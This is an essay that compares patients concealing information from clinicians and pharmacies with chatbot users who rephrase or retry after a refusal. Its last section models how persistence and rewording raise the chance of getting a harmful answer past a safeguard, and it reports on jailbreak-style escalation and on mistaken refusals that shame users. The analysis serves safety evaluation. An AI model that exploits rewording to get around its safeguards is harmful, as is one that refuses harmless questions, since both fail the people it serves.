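In *Understanding Why Patients May Not Report Suicidal Ideation at a Health Care Visit* (2019), Julie Richards and colleagues studied patients who had reported no thoughts of self-harm on a standard questionnaire and had then attempted suicide within 60 days. They found these patients through the records of Kaiser Permanente Washington, a health system in the north-western United States. Of 42 eligible patients, 26 agreed to an interview, according to Psychiatric News (2018).

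Some of the patients said they had answered truthfully. NEJM Journal Watch reports that for some, the suicidal thoughts came later, under the influence of alcohol or drugs. Others had concealed their thoughts because they feared stigma, an overreaction or a loss of autonomy, as Richards explained in an article for the Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute (2019). The sample is small and includes only patients who survived and were willing to talk, so it can't show how common each group is. Better detection of false answers would have helped only with the patients who concealed their thoughts.

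People may also answer differently depending on who or what is asking. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* describes a study in which nearly 60% of people who had reported suicidal thoughts on an app denied them in a telephone interview less than 24 hours later. Joseph Obegi, who studies such denials, blamed the way clinicians ask, saying "the problem is us". Suicidal thoughts can come and go within a day, which could explain some of these denials, but probably not so many. If people do disclose more to a device than to a person, they may sometimes tell a chatbot what they would not tell a clinician, at least until they find out that disclosure has consequences.

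Some people who answer "no" have understood the question differently. In *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors*, 1,570 people answered one general question about suicidal thoughts and then a series of more specific ones. Of the 332 who answered "no" to the general question, 46 (about 14%) later said they had thought, with varying certainty, that they should end their lives. They disclosed this minutes later in the same survey, so most of them were probably not trying to hide it. They may have thought the general question asked about something more serious than what they had experienced.

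### Asking for the same thing differently

Two randomised trials isolated the effect of wording by keeping the patient the same and changing only the request. Coroners' cases and surveys cannot do this, because their patients differ in other ways too.

Richard Kravitz and colleagues, in *Influence of patients' requests for direct-to-consumer advertised antidepressants* (2005), sent actors on 298 visits to 152 primary care doctors in three American cities. The doctors had agreed to take part but did not know which patients were actors, and they suspected an actor in only 13% of visits. In each visit, the actor played a patient with either major depression, for which an antidepressant is a standard treatment, or an adjustment disorder, a milder reaction to a stressful event (in this case losing a job), for which the benefit of a drug is doubtful. The actors either asked about a particular brand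 they had seen advertised, asked more generally whether medicine might help, or described their symptoms without asking for anything.

McKinlay, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2014) showed 192 primary care doctors videos of actors playing two patients and asked what they would prescribe. One patient had symptoms of sciatica, a nerve pain in the back and leg, and the other had arthritis of the knee. In half the sciatica videos, the patient asked for oxycodone, a strong opioid, and in half the arthritis videos, the patient asked for Celebrex, an expensive branded anti-inflammatory. In the rest, the patient asked only for something to help with the pain.

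| Patient and drug prescribed | Asked for a drug by name | Asked in general terms | Did not ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression: any antidepressant | 53% | 76% | 31% |
| Adjustment disorder: any antidepressant | 55% | 39% | 10% |
| Sciatica: oxycodone | 20% | 1% | Not tested |
| Knee arthritis: Celebrex | 53% | 24% | Not tested |

Asking for an antidepressant made a prescription more likely whether or not the patient had a strong medical case for one. A patient with an adjustment disorder who named a brand was more likely to get a drug than a patient with major depression who didn't ask. The wording of the request may also have mattered, since the general question worked better than the brand name in major depression but worse in adjustment disorder. The second difference could easily be chance, because each figure is based on only about 50 visits.

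Kravitz and colleagues also found that requests helped patients with major depression get minimally acceptable care, meaning an antidepressant, a referral to a mental health service or a follow-up within two weeks. Of those who asked in general terms, 98% received it, compared with 90% of those who named a brand and 56% of those who made no request. A doctor who dismissed every request as advertising would have left more depressed patients without treatment.

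Two years later, Epstein, Shields and colleagues (2007), in *Exploring and Validating Patient Concerns*, went back to the actors' secret recordings of the visits. They scored how far each doctor explored and acknowledged what the patient said rather than changing the subject. In the third of visits with the lowest scores, the decision to prescribe depended almost entirely on whether the patient asked for a drug, rather than on the diagnosis. Patients with adjustment disorder received a drug 48% of the time if they asked and never if they did not. For major depression, the figures were 58% and 6%.

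In the other two-thirds of visits, the diagnosis mattered about as much as the request. Patients with major depression who did not ask received a drug 36% of the time, and patients with adjustment disorder who did ask received one 31% of the time, down from 48%. Asking more questions about the symptoms of depression did not explain the difference. This suggests that a longer checklist is a poor substitute for following up what the person has just said. But Epstein and colleagues did not assign doctors to a conversational style, so the more attentive doctors may have been better at diagnosis for other reasons. The study's estimates for the low-scoring visits are also very imprecise.

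The oxycodone result is more worrying, because patients who asked for the drug were about 20 times as likely to get it, and it was probably wrong for them. Doctors generally do not recommend strong opioids for sciatica, especially for new cases, according to Medical Xpress' *Patient requests for specific drugs have major impact on prescribing* (2014). Asking for oxycodone mostly moved patients from a weaker opioid to a stronger one, and had less effect on whether they got an opioid at all. In *Physician assessments of drug seeking behavior*, Fischer, McKinlay and colleagues (2017) report that 66% of the doctors who heard the request would have prescribed some opioid, against 55% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

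Naming the drug also made more doctors suspicious. Of the 96 who heard the request, 20 listed drug-seeking as a possible diagnosis, compared with 3 of the 96 who did not. About 60% of these 23 doctors would still have prescribed an opioid, the same share as among the rest, but 23 is too few to rule out a moderate effect of suspicion on prescribing.

Fischer and colleagues asked the doctors who had heard the request to explain their thinking. More than half (52) mentioned drug-seeking, but only two of them concluded that it was the most likely explanation. The most common reason for rejecting it was that the patient seemed truthful and the story fitted. Doctors mentioned the patient's manner, the description of the pain, and sometimes the patient's job. They may well have been right, since the script described a convincing case of sciatica. But a patient who had learned the story would have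 seemed just as truthful. A chatbot that accepts a plausible reason after a refusal makes the same kind of judgement with less information.

Unlike users who reword a refused request, the actors in these trials never asked again after a refusal, so the results show only how wording affects a first attempt. The direct request also worked best in the oxycodone trial, whereas the blunt version of a harmful request is often the one a chatbot refuses. The trials are still relevant because a sentence or two led trained professionals to make very different decisions about the same symptoms.

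### Shame, fear, need and dependence

Patients' reasons for withholding information are mostly about themselves and what might happen to them. In the 2018 paper by Levy and colleagues, the most common reason was not wanting to be judged or lectured, at 82% in the younger sample and 64% in the older one. Respondents could choose several reasons. For depression, suicidal thoughts, abuse and assault, the most common reason was embarrassment, at just over 70% in both samples.

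Many people also feared losing control over what happened next. In the 2019 paper, more than half the omissions in each sample involved not wanting to take a difficult next step, such as seeing a therapist, and more than half involved not wanting the information in a medical record. This complicates the PDA's advice about patients who refuse GP contact, since many of them may only want privacy. The patients Richards and colleagues interviewed had similar fears, including that an honest answer would lead a clinician to suggest hospital immediately.

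Other patients have a need that the official route has not met. Long and colleagues found that people bought prescription drugs online partly because doctors were reluctant to prescribe them, as with opioids for pain, and partly to avoid the cost of an appointment. A patient who has been refused a drug may believe the refusal was a mistake, and may sometimes be right.

Coombes and Cooper (2019), in *Staff perceptions of prescription and over-the-counter drug dependence services in England*, interviewed 15 people who worked in drug treatment services. The staff described clients who had become dependent on painkillers without realising how addictive the drugs were, and who then hid it out of guilt. They said many clients did not see themselves as having a drug problem, because the medicine was legal and they took it for a real complaint. These are the staff's impressions, but they suggest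 that a customer who gives a pharmacist a false answer about codeine may believe much of it.

Few of these motives resemble an attacker's. Sohail and Robinson came closest to behaving like attackers, because both knew there was a check and gave false information on a form to get past it. Sohail did so repeatedly. But neither needed any technical skill, and the danger was to themselves.

Some people deceive clinicians to misuse drugs or resell them, and these studies would tend to miss them. Levy and colleagues' 2018 list of reasons did not include wanting something the clinician would otherwise refuse, and people who resell medicines are unlikely to volunteer for an interview. The research gives a good picture of why frightened or embarrassed patients hide things, but no estimate of how many others deceive clinicians for gain.

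## What medicine's countermeasures achieved and what they cost

Regulators and clinicians have responded to false answers with measures that differ mainly in how much they rely on what patients say. A limit on pack size works the same way whether or not the customer is honest, but a better-phrased question helps only if it makes honesty easier. Most of these measures also burdened patients who had told the truth.

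### Checking what the patient says

In February 2025 the pharmacy regulator, the General Pharmaceutical Council, told online pharmacies in Great Britain to stop relying on questionnaires alone for high-risk medicines. The list in its *Guidance for registered pharmacies providing pharmacy services at a distance* (2025) includes medicines that people misuse, medicines that are especially dangerous in overdose, treatments that need long-term monitoring, and weight-loss drugs. Before supplying any of these, a prescriber should confirm the customer's identity, verify the information they gave, and ask for their GP's details and permission to contact the GP. A prescriber who cannot verify the information should direct the customer to a service that can assess them properly.

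How strict the check is depends on the medicine. For weight-loss drugs, the prescriber must confirm the customer's weight, height or body mass index (BMI) another way, such as through a video consultation or clinical records; a phone call is not enough. For long-term conditions, the prescriber must consult the customer's records or another clinician. But the general rule for high-risk medicines also accepts "timely two-way communication with the person" as verification. A live conversation can expose an inconsistent story, but it is not strictly independent verification because every answer still comes from the customer, just as a chatbot that asks a follow-up question still relies on the user's answer.

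Customers can also still refuse to let the prescriber contact their GP, as Ania Sohail did. The GPhC had proposed that prescribers supply high-risk medicines to these customers only in exceptional circumstances. The published guidance instead asks prescribers to assess the risk to the customer and write down their reasons.

Some of these safeguards were already in place when Kim Robinson died. In its 2022 guidance, the GPhC told pharmacies to obtain GP details and consent before supplying medicines that needed extra safeguards. The Minister of State for Health (2025) told her coroner in a reply that the GPhC considered her medicine to be one of these, although it did not name the medicine until the new guidance. The minister did not commit to two other changes that the online prescriber had suggested. Unless an appropriate organisation said that pharmacies should ask about suicidal thoughts,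 the GPhC would not check that they did, and prescribers would continue to decide how much to supply at once.

The GPhC had consulted on its proposals in autumn 2024. According to its *Survey on guidance for registered pharmacies providing pharmacy services at a distance*, 59 of 85 respondents (69%) thought the changes would improve safety, and 16 disagreed. All 97 patients and members of the public in a separate survey wanted further safeguards for medicines likely to cause death or serious harm.

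The objections came mostly from organisations. Some argued that checks would delay treatment, particularly antibiotics for sexual infections, and that people might not seek care if their GP would hear about it. Others said GPs had no time to answer questions from private companies. Some respondents feared vulnerable patients would turn to unregulated sellers. Other respondents thought the proposals were too weak, because a customer could fake a document, put someone else in front of the camera or try several suppliers. The most common request was for stricter requirements, such as changing "should" to "must". In *GPhC's latest guidance on online prescribing still does not go far enough* (2025), the PDA called the final version a missed opportunity.

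The best evidence on what happened next is the GPhC's *Weight management medicines and services* (2026), which analyses 77 inspection reports from 2024 and 2025 that mentioned weight-loss services. Inspectors marked 106 of 2,002 standards (5.3%) as unmet or needing improvement, but many of the 26 standards in each inspection have little to do with prescribing. On the standard for identifying and managing risks, 49 of the 77 pharmacies (64%) fell short. Inspectors repeatedly found pharmacies with no process for independently verifying weight, though the GPhC does not report how many. The analysis combines inspections from before and after February 2025, so it cannot show whether the guidance changed anything.

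Complaints to the GPhC about weight-loss services rose from 208 in 2024 to 1,099 in 2025. Publicity about the new rules probably explains part of the increase, and many complaints concerned deliveries, refunds and prices. About 11% concerned BMI verification. The GPhC analysed complaints as people first reported them, not what later investigations found.

Some of the complaints were about harm caused by the checks. Pharmacies rejected weights that wheelchair users recorded on a hoist scale. Others asked customers for photographs in underwear or tight clothing, and some wrongly told them that the GPhC required this. GP practices objected that online prescribers were asking them to decide whether a drug was suitable, which gave them extra work and responsibility for someone else's prescription.

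The checks have also led people to find new ways round them. The complaints included evidence that pharmacies had used online weight-loss forums to point out ways of bypassing checks, or to promote sellers that lacked them. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Staying safe with online pharmacies* describes a significant rise in patients using AI tools to alter the photographs they submit. ITV News found, according to Pharmacy Business, that people with eating disorders could still get weight-loss medicines online after the guidance changed. People with eating disorders have a strong reason to conceal them, and photograph checks still rely on evidence that the customer controls.

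Nobody seems to have measured how many customers moved to unregulated sellers. The GPhC inspects only registered pharmacies, so its reports would miss most of those customers.

### Sharing records between prescribers

American states have gone further in linking one provider's records to another's. In a prescription drug monitoring programme, pharmacies report each controlled drug they dispense to a state database, where a prescriber can see what a patient has already received through other doctors. Many states require prescribers to check the database before prescribing, and the number with this rule rose from two in 2013 to 36 in 2020 (Joshi, Jent and colleagues, 2025, *Racial and Ethnic Differences in the Effects of Prescription Drug Monitoring Program*).

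The information seems to change what doctors do. *Responsible Prescribing of Opioids for Chronic Non-Cancer Pain*, a review, found one controlled trial, of 754 American patients who had each obtained opioids from at least three prescribers and three pharmacies within three months. For some of these patients, researchers sent the prescribers a record of the patient's prescriptions and a letter on safer prescribing. Over the following year, those patients' numbers of prescribers, pharmacies and opioid prescriptions fell further than in the control group, by about 24%, 16% and 15%. The trial did not measure overdoses.

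A legal duty to check affects many more patients. *Exploring Non-Pharmacological Interventions as Part of Multimodal Management to Prevent Opioid Misuse* reports that Wen and colleagues studied Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, and found about 9% fewer opioid prescriptions where monitoring programmes operated. But part of such a fall may come from the effort of checking rather than from what the records contain. Alpert, Dykstra and Jacobson (2024), in *Hassle Costs versus Information*, studied Kentucky's duty to check and found that doctors also prescribed less to patients who had not been taking opioids. Those patients would have had little or nothing in the database to alarm a doctor, so the effort of checking is the likelier explanation.

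In an earlier version of the paper, Alpert and colleagues estimated that this effort explained most of the decline. They also found that it did not deter doctors from prescribing to the patients who would benefit most, which suggests many of the lost prescriptions were of doubtful value. Even so, the policy was meant to identify people visiting several doctors, and it worked largely by making every prescription more troublesome.

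The evidence on deaths is much less encouraging. Of 17 observational studies in a review summarised by NEJM Journal Watch, ten suggested that monitoring might reduce fatal opioid overdoses, but three found more deaths from heroin after monitoring programmes began. The obvious explanation is that some people who could no longer get prescription opioids bought illegal ones, which are more dangerous because their strength is unpredictable.

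Joshi and colleagues looked at later years, when illegally made fentanyl, a very strong opioid, was causing most opioid deaths. They compared overdose deaths across 1,340 counties from 2013 to 2020, allowing for population, income and several other state laws. The table gives the estimated change in the death rate after a state introduced a duty to check.

| Group | All drug overdoses | All opioid overdoses | Overdoses of prescription-type opioids |
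|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 11% higher | 15% higher | 2% lower (could be chance) |
| White | 10% higher | 14% higher | 4% lower (could be chance) |
| Black | 11% higher | 23% higher | 11% higher |
| Hispanic | 24% higher | 32% higher | 14% higher |

If these figures reflect cause and effect, the duty to check did little to reduce deaths from the drugs it covered and increased deaths overall, with the largest increases among Black and Hispanic people. In the same analysis, though, laws that made naloxone, the antidote to an opioid overdose, easier to get were also associated with a 5% rise in overdose deaths. Naloxone saves lives, so a more likely explanation is that states passed both kinds of law when deaths were already rising. Fentanyl also reached different states at different times, and the model did not measure its supply directly. The results are therefore weak evidence that monitoring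 caused deaths, but they count against the hope that it would clearly save lives once a dangerous alternative was easy to find.

Australia is a useful comparison because most opioid deaths there involve prescription drugs. In 2020 Victoria made it compulsory to check a database, and the national government tightened opioid subsidies at almost the same time. *Prescription opioid supply-restricting policies and hospital use by people prescribed opioid medications* (Nielsen, Picco and colleagues, 2025) compared patients taking opioids with similar patients who were not.

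Opioid-related emergency visits had been rising in the first group and then began to fall, although the change in trend did not differ significantly from the comparison group's. Emergency visits involving other substances rose abruptly by about 11 per 100,000 patients relative to the comparison group, then fell below their earlier level within two years. Nielsen and colleagues found no significant change in visits for self-harm. They conclude that some restrictions can reduce opioid harm without causing lasting harm of other kinds.

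That conclusion may be too favourable. To count as an opioid patient in a given month, a person needed at least two opioid prescriptions in the previous six months. Anyone whose doctor stopped prescribing would soon have left the group, so the study could have missed later harm to the people the policy affected most. The changes also coincided with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, which the researchers could adjust for only approximately.

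*Opioid deprescribing*, a review of opioid policies, reports that use of the databases can also strain trust between patients and doctors and lead to undertreated pain and distress. A record of four prescribers looks the same whether the patient was collecting drugs or had moved house, changed insurer and had a tooth out.

### Limiting how much a customer can buy

A limit on quantity doesn't depend on whether the buyer is honest. In September 1998 the British government reduced the amount of paracetamol, a common painkiller, that pharmacies and shops could sell in one pack, with a lower limit for shops. The idea was that many overdoses are impulsive and involve whatever is already in the house. A determined person could still visit several shops, but that would take time, during which a suicidal crisis might pass.

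Keith Hawton and colleagues (2013), in *Long term effect of reduced pack sizes of paracetamol on poisoning deaths and liver transplant activity in England and Wales*, compared paracetamol deaths with the trend before packs were made smaller. They estimated 17 fewer deaths per quarter from suicide or undetermined causes, which is a fall of 43% and amounts to about 765 fewer deaths over the 11¼ years they studied. They saw no sign that people had switched to other poisons, since deaths from those also fell slightly.

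That fall in other poisonings is the main reason to doubt the size of the effect. Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed (2007), in *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*, found similar declines in deaths from aspirin and antidepressants, which suggested that the new packs might have coincided with a general decline. Hawton and colleagues had more years of data and found that their estimate changed little when they allowed for other poisonings and for suicides overall. Their analysis is the stronger of the two, but there was no comparison group that kept the old packs, so some of the 765 deaths might have been avoided anyway.

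The burden on everyone else was small. People with regular pain had to buy paracetamol more often, but nobody had to answer personal questions or prove anything, and shop staff did not have to guess who was at risk.

Ireland's 2010 rules on codeine relied much more on pharmacists' judgement. The pharmacy regulator told pharmacists to keep codeine products out of customers' reach, to be personally involved in each sale, and to supply them only for short-term use when other painkillers were unsuitable. This made casual purchases harder, but customers could still learn what to say to get codeine.

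There is little evidence that the Irish rules worked. *A mixed-methods systematic review of the prevalence, reasons, associated harms* (Algarni, Hadi and colleagues, 2021), which covers non-prescription medicines, cites a survey of psychiatric inpatients by Agyapong and colleagues. The survey found codeine dependence in 6.7% of 117 patients before the rules and 4.2% of 126 afterwards, or about eight people and then five. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. Ireland's poisons centre received 1,851 calls about codeine between 2005 and 2016, 70% of them involving non-prescription products, but that total combines years before and after the rules, so it is little evidence of their effect.

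Australia made all codeine prescription-only in 2018, so pharmacists no longer decided who could buy it. Cairns, Schaffer and colleagues (2020), in *Codeine use and harms in Australia*, found that codeine sales fell by about half and that calls about codeine poisoning also dropped, without an obvious shift to stronger opioids. This is better evidence of benefit than there is for Ireland. But people who had used codeine sensibly for an occasional bad headache now needed a doctor's appointment to get it.

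### Asking about suicide in a way that people can answer

Clinicians have to ask patients what they are thinking, because checks and limits do not help them find out. Many have worried that asking about suicide might put the idea into someone's head. Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues (2014), in *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?*, reviewed 13 studies and found no significant increase in suicidal thoughts after people were asked about them.

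How clinicians ask about suicidal thoughts may matter a great deal. For *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?* (2017), Rose McCabe and colleagues reviewed 319 video recordings of British psychiatric appointments and found 83 exchanges about suicidal thoughts. Every exchange began with a yes-or-no question, and three-quarters of these questions were phrased to expect a "no", such as "No thoughts of harming yourself?" Patients were significantly more likely to deny suicidal thoughts when asked this way. About a quarter of patients answered with a story that suggested mixed feelings, and the psychiatrists tended to press them for a yes or no. After a "no", the psychiatrists changed the subject.

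The study was observational, so the psychiatrists may have chosen the negative form for patients who already seemed well. But the finding fits what patients in other studies said about fearing an overreaction. Patients can tell from a question worded to invite a "no" which answer will cause less trouble.

Clinical training offers several alternatives. A clinician can first mention that many people in a similar situation have suicidal thoughts, which makes it less shameful to say "yes". They can also ask about specific experiences instead of using one general label, or let a patient who gives an ambivalent answer keep talking. These techniques are sensible, but researchers have rarely tested whether they lead to fewer suicide attempts. The techniques also cannot remove a patient's well-founded fear of what will happen if they answer truthfully.

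Safety planning gives the patient something useful in return for being open. The clinician and patient write down the patient's own warning signs, things that help, people to contact, and ways to make their surroundings safer. Barbara Stanley, Gregory Brown and colleagues (2018) studied 1,640 suicidal patients in the emergency departments of American veterans' hospitals. Some hospitals offered a safety plan and follow-up phone calls, and others gave their usual care. Over six months, 3.0% of patients in the safety plan group showed suicidal behaviour, compared with 5.3% in the usual care group. Patients who received a plan were also about twice as likely to attend mental health treatment afterwards.

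The researchers did not assign patients to hospitals at random, and the phone calls may have helped as much as the plan. However, a later meta-analysis also found a benefit. Nuij, van Ballegooijen and colleagues (2021) combined six studies with 3,536 participants and found 43% less suicidal behaviour among people who received this kind of plan, but no reduction in suicidal thoughts. A plan may help people get through a crisis without making it less painful, and it requires little beyond staff time.

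### Why NICE advises against risk scales

Many clinics have used scales that turn a patient's answers and history into a suicide risk score. In its 2022 guideline on self-harm, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidance for England, advised clinicians not to use such scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide whom to treat or discharge. It gave the same advice about sorting people into low, medium and high risk.

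Part of the problem is arithmetic. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 patients will die by suicide, and that a scale correctly identifies 80% of those who will and 80% of those who won't. It will flag 80 of the 100, but also 1,980 of the other 9,900. Fewer than 4% of the flagged patients (80 of 2,060) will die by suicide, and 20 of the 100 who die will have had a reassuring score.

Real scales perform about as badly as this. Carter, Milner and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments*, combined results from 70 studies. Of the patients the instruments classed as high risk, 5.5% later died by suicide. Quinlivan, Cooper and colleagues (2017) followed 483 people in England who had gone to hospital after harming themselves, and 30% harmed themselves again within six months. The scales predicted this no better than a simple rating by the clinician or by the patients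 themselves.

A falsely high score can bring unwanted supervision, but a falsely low one is worse if the score decides who gets help. A scale that relies on patients' answers also has the same weakness as the pharmacy questionnaire, because a patient who wants to go home can usually tell which answers will allow it. NICE advises clinicians to ask instead what each person needs and how to keep them safe, whatever their apparent level of risk. If care does not depend on reaching a threshold, patients have less reason to exaggerate or conceal. However, a proper assessment takes a skilled person's time, whereas almost anyone can add up a score.

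### Pseudoaddiction and the risk of assuming too much

When patients press for a drug, clinicians still have to judge why. In 1989 David Weissman and David Haddox described a 17-year-old with leukaemia whose doctors were giving him too little pain relief. He asked for more, and his behaviour became more dramatic as his requests failed. The staff began to suspect addiction, and he and the staff stopped trusting each other. Weissman and Haddox called his behaviour "pseudoaddiction", because it looked like addiction but came from undertreated pain.

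The idea was humane and probably described that patient correctly. It also gave doctors a reason to question their own part in the behaviour they disliked. But it came from a single case of cancer pain, and other writers soon applied it to people with many kinds of long-term pain.

Greene and Chambers (2015), in *Pseudoaddiction: Fact or Fiction?*, found 224 articles that discussed the idea. Only 18 added to it or questioned it, and none had tested whether the condition existed. Twelve of the 18 supported the idea, including all four that acknowledged funding from drug companies. Haddox had by then become an executive at Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin. American states later alleged in lawsuits that Purdue and other companies had used pseudoaddiction in their marketing to persuade doctors to prescribe more opioids when patients showed signs of addiction.

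The proposed test for pseudoaddiction was to relieve the pain and see whether the behaviour stopped. But a person dependent on opioids may also become calm and cooperative after a larger dose, at least for a while. The test can therefore seem to confirm that the patient was only in pain, even when the extra prescription is making an addiction worse.

Assuming the worst of patients has also done harm. Nielsen and colleagues cite American research that links restricting or stopping opioids to withdrawal symptoms, uncontrolled pain and suicide attempts. Some of those patients were both dependent and in pain, so neither "addict" nor "pain patient" would have fully described them.

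A doctor who cannot tell which explanation is right has options besides refusing the requested drug or handing it over. They can take the pain seriously, offer another treatment or a small supply, and arrange to see the patient again within days, when they will know more.

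## Modelling a user who asks again after a refusal

Doctors can choose when to see a patient again, but after a chatbot refuses, the user decides whether to retry, often within seconds. To estimate how often ordinary users get past a safeguard, a developer needs to know how many of them ask again, what they change, and how much the change helps.

### What users do after a refusal

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used chance variation in existing chat logs to measure the effect of a refusal. An experiment that refused some users at random and answered others would have required the model to answer requests it ought to refuse. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers it. One request for an invented television episode based on the film *Encanto* appeared word for word in ten conversations with a version of GPT-4, which refused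 it nine times and answered it once.

Kireyev took conversations with 15 models from two public collections, recorded between 2023 and 2025, and kept those whose opening message a moderation tool had scored as at least slightly risky. A language model then labelled each first reply as a refusal or not. Kireyev measured how many refused users sent another message, and compared them with users who had sent similar messages and received an answer, because people who send riskier messages tend to leave sooner whatever the reply. With Koala-13B, an older open model, refused users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue, but after adjustment the gap was only 3 points, which could have been chance.

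Thirteen combinations of model and collection had enough data. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, with the largest fall for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, users may have been more likely to continue after a refusal, by about 8 points, though the estimate ranged from 6 points less likely to 22 points more likely.

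Most users who continued after a refusal still wanted the same thing. Kireyev had a model sort all 3,046 follow-up messages, and of those that were not blank, 58% retried or rephrased the refused request. Another 20% escalated with jailbreak-style tactics such as manipulation or threats, 10% changed the subject and 8% complained. But people also ask again after the model answers. In a sample of such conversations, 83% of follow-ups repeated or refined the request, and fewer than 7% used jailbreak tactics.

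These counts give a rough estimate of the persistence rate. In the 13 combinations, the models refused 22,242 opening requests, and users sent another message after about 14% of these refusals. They retried or escalated after about 9%, or 11% counting blank messages, which made the model reply again. The true rate is probably higher, because anyone who started a new conversation counts as having left. In the three largest sets of conversations, Kireyev matched pairs of near-identical messages where the model had refused one and answered the other. Between 77% and 84% of these pairs came from the same internet address, so many people apparently sent the same request in more than one conversation.

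Both collections come from free research sites that attracted enthusiasts and testers, and none of the models is current. People in distress may be much more or much less persistent than these users.

### Why a refusal can feel like an accusation

Logs record that someone left but not why. Interviews by Tang and colleagues help explain why, although only six of the interviewees were users. They recruited the interviewees from a survey of 32 users and 21 mental health professionals, all in the United States. Thirteen of the 32 users had received a refusal while looking for support.

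Several of the users interviewed took a refusal as a judgement on themselves. One felt ashamed when the chatbot told her she was bringing up something inappropriate. The man whose remark about alcohol and ageing drew a refusal no longer felt that the chatbot was on his side, and began to wonder what would happen to what he had told it. Another user had been thinking about how to use a prayer in a ritual when the chatbot said it could not break curses, which the user found insulting.

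The wording of refusals may encourage this reaction. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models. In 70% of refusals, the model's reason was that the request was harmful, illegal or otherwise wrong. Only 6% cited the model's own rules, and 23% gave no reason. Even when the request concerned suicide or self-harm, about 40% of refusals presented it as wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the figure was 4% or less.

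Li and colleagues did not test how users react to these refusals, and some of the requests deserved a reproach. But a model that refuses someone by mistake is likely to use the same language. One user whom Tang and colleagues interviewed preferred the approach of Replika, a companion app, which apologised and said it was still learning to talk about the topic.

People responded to refusals in different ways. One man, who lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre, was angry and sad but later decided that ChatGPT had been right to tell him to seek help. Another user accepted that the software was being cautious, yet "still felt like nobody could help me". A third moved to Gemini. None of the three described rewording the request, and all of them might look the same in a log, as users who stopped after a refusal.

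The sample is too small to show how common each reaction is, and the volunteers may have had unusually memorable experiences. Still, a developer cannot assume that a user who leaves has given up or is safe.

### The retry model

A simple model shows how the pass rate and the persistence rate combine. Let *p* be the pass rate and *c* the persistence rate, and suppose that neither changes from one attempt to the next. The user gets the harmful answer on the first attempt with probability *p*. Otherwise the model refuses, and with probability *c* the user tries again and is back where they started. If *P* is the chance of eventually getting the answer, then

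*P* = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *c* × *P*

Moving the terms that contain *P* to one side gives

*P* = *p* / (1 − *c*(1 − *p*))

The average number of attempts is 1 / (1 − *c*(1 − *p*)), so *P* is the pass rate multiplied by the average number of attempts.

Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt has a 2% chance of getting the answer and that half of users try again after each refusal. Users then make about two attempts on average, and 3.9% eventually get the answer. If 90% try again after each refusal, they make about eight and a half attempts on average, and 17% eventually get it.

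Ordinary users seldom send exactly the same words each time, though. Suppose that after the first refusal the user drops an overt cue or adds a purpose, and the pass rate rises to 0.2 for every later attempt. With *c* at 0.5, the chance becomes

*P* = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.5 × 0.2 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.18

| Persistence rate | Pass rate stays at 0.02 | Pass rate rises to 0.2 after the first refusal |
|---|---|---|
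| 0.1 | 2.2% | 4.1% |
| 0.5 | 3.9% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 17% | 65% |

At a persistence rate of 0.5, a single effective change of wording helps the user slightly more than raising persistence to 0.9 without rewording. A developer who tested only first requests would record a pass rate of 2% in every case. The persistent user in the bottom right of the table, who makes four attempts on average, succeeds about as often as an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts, each with a 2% chance of success.

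The top row is closest to the rough estimate from Kireyev's logs. If real persistence is that low, asking again adds little to overall risk, which depends mostly on the pass rate for first requests.

A developer can reduce *P* by making reworded requests less likely to pass or by making users less likely to try again. The second is a poor aim because the formula counts everyone who stops as safe, including people who move to another chatbot and try again there, possibly with a higher pass rate.

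Discouraging users from asking again also harms those with harmless questions. For them, *P* is the chance of eventually getting an answer they should have had at once. If a model wrongly refuses such a question half the time, and half of users ask again after each refusal, a third never get an answer. If harsher refusals cut the persistence rate to 0.1, nearly half never do.

### Where attempts are not independent

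The formula assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier attempts. *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Granting Multiple Tries* (Kortemeyer, 2014), which analysed physics students' repeated attempts at numerical homework problems, suggests that this can be a fair approximation. After the first one or two attempts, students solved problems and gave up at roughly constant rates, which Kortemeyer took as a sign that they were not learning from their mistakes.

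The fit was not perfect. If students solved a problem or gave up at constant rates, the numbers doing each should shrink equally fast from one attempt to the next. But in the course with practically unlimited attempts, the number solving it shrank somewhat faster. Chatbots also differ from marking software, which accepts only a correct answer however often a student tries.

Some requests get past a model more easily than others. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, with varying random settings. One model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave the same kind of reply all 20 times to 68% of the requests, and its replies to the rest varied. Its replies to the 15 self-harm requests were the most consistent of any category. Requests with obviously alarming words also got slightly more consistent replies. A user who drops those words may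 therefore turn a request that the model reliably refuses into one that it refuses less consistently, although Larsen did not test rewording.

When requests differ like this, putting an average pass rate into the formula overstates the risk. Suppose a tenth of requests have a pass rate of 20% and the rest never pass, giving an average of 2%. With a persistence rate of 0.9, users eventually get answers to 71% of the first group and none of the second. That is 7% overall, whereas the formula gave 17%. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found the same pattern in data from repeated attacks on leading models. The formula worked well for each harmful request, but the average success rate over all requests rose much more slowly because some had extremely low pass rates.

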